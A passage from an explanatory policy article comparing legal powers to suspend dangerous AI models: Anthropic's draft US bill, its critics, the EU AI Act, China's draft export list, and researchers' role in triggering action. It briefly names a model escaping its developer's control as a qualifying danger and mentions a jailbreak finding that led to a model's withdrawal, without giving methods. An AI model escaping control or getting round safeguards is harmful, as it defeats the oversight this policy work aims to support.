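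Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger must be foreseeable and near, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm must also meet SB 53's threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The first suspension would last 45 days.

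Critics argue that this makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the department's expertise, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew the suspension.

Suppose a judge agrees that the model in the running example is dangerous, and Commerce wants the six-month delay that the five researchers asked for. If each renewal also lasts 45 days, Commerce has to win four times. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning each time, its chance of getting the full six months is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The renewals have a purpose, though, because the case for delay should weaken as software makers repair the flaws.

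The requirement that harm be imminent may be a greater obstacle. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. If a judge required harm to be more likely than not, Commerce could stop a model with a 60 per cent chance of causing $1.1 billion in damage but not one with a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion, even though the second model's expected damage is about 15 times as high.

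Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which includes his statement, thezvi argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue its case afterwards. Workplace-safety law, which Cimino had used as a comparison, already lets the government get a temporary court order without warning the employer. A similar rule for AI would meet most of the need for speed, and a judge could examine secret evidence in a closed hearing.

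The draft has an important advantage over most existing rules because it would also let a judge stop a developer from using a model internally. But it would override state laws on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Wiblin thinks one clause, apparently unfinished, was meant to stop states from halting models too. Cimino promised to revise the limits on state law and said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in regulating whether a developer is able to shut down its model.

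He also wrote that the bill would leave export controls in place, which weakens its protection for developers. The draft bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Commerce itself runs the export controls. Instead of proving its case to a judge within the bill's limits, Commerce could send another letter without going to a judge or setting an expiry date. To make the court procedure binding, Congress would have to stop Commerce from using export law to avoid it.

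The bill was still a private draft in early November. It competes with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risks. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict. Like the whistleblower bill, any of these that has not passed by January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

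Eight states have sued OpenAI, asking a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, thezvi reports.

### Europe and China

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but can skip this in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

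This protects a developer more than the letter to Anthropic did, but the Commission still has a lot of freedom. The Act lets it restrict a model where this is "necessary and appropriate" and sets no expiry date.

In October, China's government published a draft list of technologies to be placed under export controls, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The draft also covers models trained on important Chinese data, and agents for sensitive settings such as defence.

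Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services. A developer might need permission to transfer a new model's weights abroad, but weights that are already public would be exempt. The American order restricted use of a hosted model. Restricting the transfer of the model itself, as the Chinese draft would, fits the usual idea of an export better and takes effect before strangers have copies.

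China's commerce ministry promised immediate clearance for open-source technology once a developer files the paperwork. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the rule mainly gives the government advance notice of what developers will publish. If officials can delay it, they will decide whether Chinese researchers can share their best models publicly.

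The leaderboard test might catch a model like the one in the running example, whose more efficient training method keeps it under the computing limit.

The table compares these powers and the Atlantic Council's proposal.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | How to challenge it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Commerce Department | No published test | Until withdrawn | Limited court review | Controls on Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June; Commerce says it can use such tools again |
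| Atlantic Council proposal | Commerce, on a CAISI finding | Broad, continuing harm | 30 days, renewable | Appeal | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, renewable | Argue the case before the judge | Private draft in November |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | Reply to the Commission, then go to court | In force |
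| China's draft list | Export licensing authorities | That the technology is on the list | While it stays on the list | Depends on the final rules | Consultation due to end on November 15 |

### Where researchers come in

These procedures mostly protect the company. If Commerce asked a judge to suspend the five researchers' model, the company would choose the lawyers and decide what to argue. A researcher who thought the government had misunderstood a test would have no right to explain it to the judge, and one who agreed with the government would have to rely on whistleblower law to say so.

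Researchers do help produce the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator would be legally required to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, so the developer could not lawfully keep the warning private. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the European Commission to a risk from a particular model. Neither the evaluator nor the panel decides what happens next, but each has a recognised way to start the process.

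The Amazon researchers had much less control over the consequences of their finding. They had shown that someone could get around a safeguard, and within days hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model. If that can happen again, a researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak may hesitate to report it. The Atlantic Council is similarly concerned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. Published criteria would help by letting researchers predict whether a report would lead to a repair or a shutdown.

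A rule gives researchers a procedure if it specifies what evidence counts, lets them submit it and requires someone to answer. The June letter did none of this. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model they worked on, and they could contest this only through their employer.

Congress could give researchers a larger role without letting them stop a model on their own. Wiblin suggests that state attorneys general should be able to take a case to the federal judge when the Commerce Secretary will not. Congress could also give this right to registered evaluators and to safety researchers at the developer. Suppose each person with this right has an even chance of overlooking or ignoring a real danger. The chance that nobody takes it to the judge is then 50 per cent with one such person, but only about 3 per cent with five who decide independently.

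Letting more people bring cases would also lead to more mistaken ones, but the judge could dismiss those. Each researcher could only ask for a decision, which avoids the problem that arises when any one of several researchers can publish a dangerous method. The team's two foreign members could ask too, unless the first order barred them from examining the model.
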